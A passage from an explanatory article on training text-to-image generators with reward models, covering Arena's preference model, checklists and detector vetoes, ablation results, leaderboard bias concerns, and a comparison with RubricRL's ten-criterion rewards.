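Gemini chose the averaged FLUX.2-dev model over the original 66.0% of the time, more than the 60% implied by people's votes. *Arena-T2I Hard* found a similar gap in a direct comparison, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore and the checklist of requested content. People chose the trained generator over the original in 55.9% of 760 votes, and Gemini chose it 60.9% of the time.

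### The company behind the leaderboard

All six authors are affiliated with Arena, which runs the leaderboard and supplied the votes and prompts used in training. Blind voting prevents voters from favouring the company's models by name, but a generator trained on Arena users' choices could do better with those users than with other people.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a large effect of this kind on Arena's language-model leaderboard. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test derived from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also showed that a company could raise its score by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Ban and colleagues give leaderboard scores for three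 trained versions and mention no others.

Some of their results are less tied to Arena. The averaged model won 60.1% of Gemini's comparisons on 791 prompts from another source. Using PickScore, which wasn't trained on Arena's votes, they reached 62.6% on the Arena prompts. They reached 61.5% with a tenth of the training prompts, which they plan to publish so that others can repeat the experiment. But these results depend on Gemini's judgments, and the votes came only from Arena's users.

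The votes also measure general appeal, and following the prompt is only part of that. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested 11 generators on 310 long prompts, with about 30 questions per prompt on the requested content. Recraft V4 was 29th on the public leaderboard and Hunyuan-Image 3.0 was 15th, but in this test Recraft came fourth and Hunyuan tenth. A gain of 69 points is therefore good evidence that Arena users like the images better, but much weaker evidence that the images contain what people asked for.

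### Which parts mattered

The table shows how often the trained FLUX.2-dev beat the original as the researchers added parts to the reward. Each judge has one column for training with Arena's preference model and one for training with PickScore.

| Training | Gemini, Arena model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
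| Requested content added | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Unwanted additions added | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Detectors added | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Averaged model | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The checklist of requested content brought the largest gain in Gemini's comparisons, but it needs a preference reward beside it, since the checklist alone won only 36.6% of them. Zheng and colleagues had improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a mixture of rewards that includes PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and GenEval. On FLUX.2-dev, that mixture won even fewer comparisons, 29.0%, so rewards that improve a weak generator can harm a strong one.

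Applying the checklist of unwanted additions to every prompt lowered Gemini's win rate from 64.2% to 60.5% with Arena's preference model and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. Running the style detector on every prompt lowered it from 63.5% to 55.9% with Arena's model but made no difference with PickScore. Replacing the veto with a reward for images that pass the detectors lowered the win rate the most, from 63.5% to 52.6% with Arena's model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

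These results support using detectors as a veto rather than a bonus, but they don't show that detectors are worth having. Adding them left the overall win rate about the same or slightly lower. They may have helped when models were averaged, because averaging two versions from the run with detectors worked less well (64.4% and 56.1%) than averaging models from the two different runs. However, there was no control that averaged two separate runs without detectors. If that average did equally well, the benefit would come from combining independent runs rather than from the detectors.

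More votes improved the preference model, though unevenly. After training with both checklists, the generator won 53.7% of Gemini's comparisons when the preference model had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

Differences of one or two points mean little. The 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way and don't include variation between training runs, since Ban and colleagues trained each setting once. They also chose the best of five saved versions using the same prompts they report results on, which makes the win rates slightly too high.

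The ranking was the same for Ideogram-4. With Arena's model, it won 26.6% of Gemini's comparisons after training on preference alone, 40.1% when the reward also covered requested content, and 55.3% when it covered unwanted additions as well. All these runs needed an extra reward for correct lettering, because training had damaged the generator's ability to write text. The researchers saw no clear exploits in the final version, so they used no detectors.

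### Exploits that nobody has noticed

A detector can catch only the flaws it was designed to find. Neither of Arena's detectors would flag the bent rackets and duplicated limbs that Janus-Pro produced, and a checklist built from the prompt is unlikely to mention them. ArtifactReward could serve as an additional detector, but it also misses some flaws.

A known exploit can also return in a form that its detector misses. The text detector would probably flag "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles, but it would pass a correctly spelled "six turtles". If the label also misled the content judge, training could favour generators that spell it correctly. The checklist of unwanted additions might catch the label, but only if the prompt was strict.

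The search for exploits may also have missed some. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures, almost exactly the number of prompts on which Gemini rated the model a clear loser. If the failures came from those prompts, the researchers would not have seen flaws that Gemini failed to detect or scored favorably. They don't report searching again after adding the detectors, or how often garbled text or photographic drift occurred before and after. It would be safer for people to examine a random sample of images after every run, including some that had beaten the original generator's.

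Every part of the reward also uses Qwen3.6-27B. The preference model is built on it, and it answers the checklists and runs the detectors, so all the parts could miss the same flaws.

### RubricRL's ten criteria

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, put everything into one checklist and use no preference model. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini writes several sets of criteria and then picks the ten most important. Usually six or seven concern the request and the rest cover looks and realism. If the prompt describes a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, the criteria might include exactly one white cat, navy and white stripes on the sweater, and realistic lighting. The same model then marks each criterion 1 or 0:

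reward = criteria met / 10

Ten marks allow 11 different rewards, so ties should be less common than with the single written score that failed in PromptEcho's experiment. Surprisingly, graded marks worked less well than pass-or-fail ones. A generator based on the language model Phi-3 scored 0.817 on GenEval with graded marks and 0.847 with pass-or-fail marks.

Feng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to raise FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.812 to 0.897 and a Qwen-Image model's from 0.841 to 0.909. Using HPSv2 as the reward lowered both scores. Ten people checked 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. They found 98.1% of the criteria consistent with the prompt and agreed with o4-mini's marks 94.8% of the time.

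The marks were less reliable for counting, especially when objects overlapped in poor images. The counting score of the weakest generator tested stayed at about 0.25 after training. The choice of judge greatly affected the Phi-3 generator, which reached 0.847 with o4-mini, 0.812 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 0.791 with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

A developer can change what RubricRL rewards by editing the instructions for writing criteria, without collecting votes. But a serious flaw may lower an image's score only slightly. An image that fails one criterion because of garbled text loses 0.1, which it can regain by meeting another criterion. Arena's veto would cancel all the reward the image had gained from the preference model.

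*Arena-T2I Hard* compared its own reward, PickScore plus the checklist of requested content, with an imitation of RubricRL that had an average of 15.5 criteria per prompt. The generator trained with PickScore won overall when Gemini compared the images. On faithfulness alone, the RubricRL version won 54.8% of the time. The researchers got this figure by searching Gemini's written explanations for keywords, a method that failed for 30% to 40% of the comparisons. PickScore seems to have made the images look better but somewhat less faithful to the prompts.
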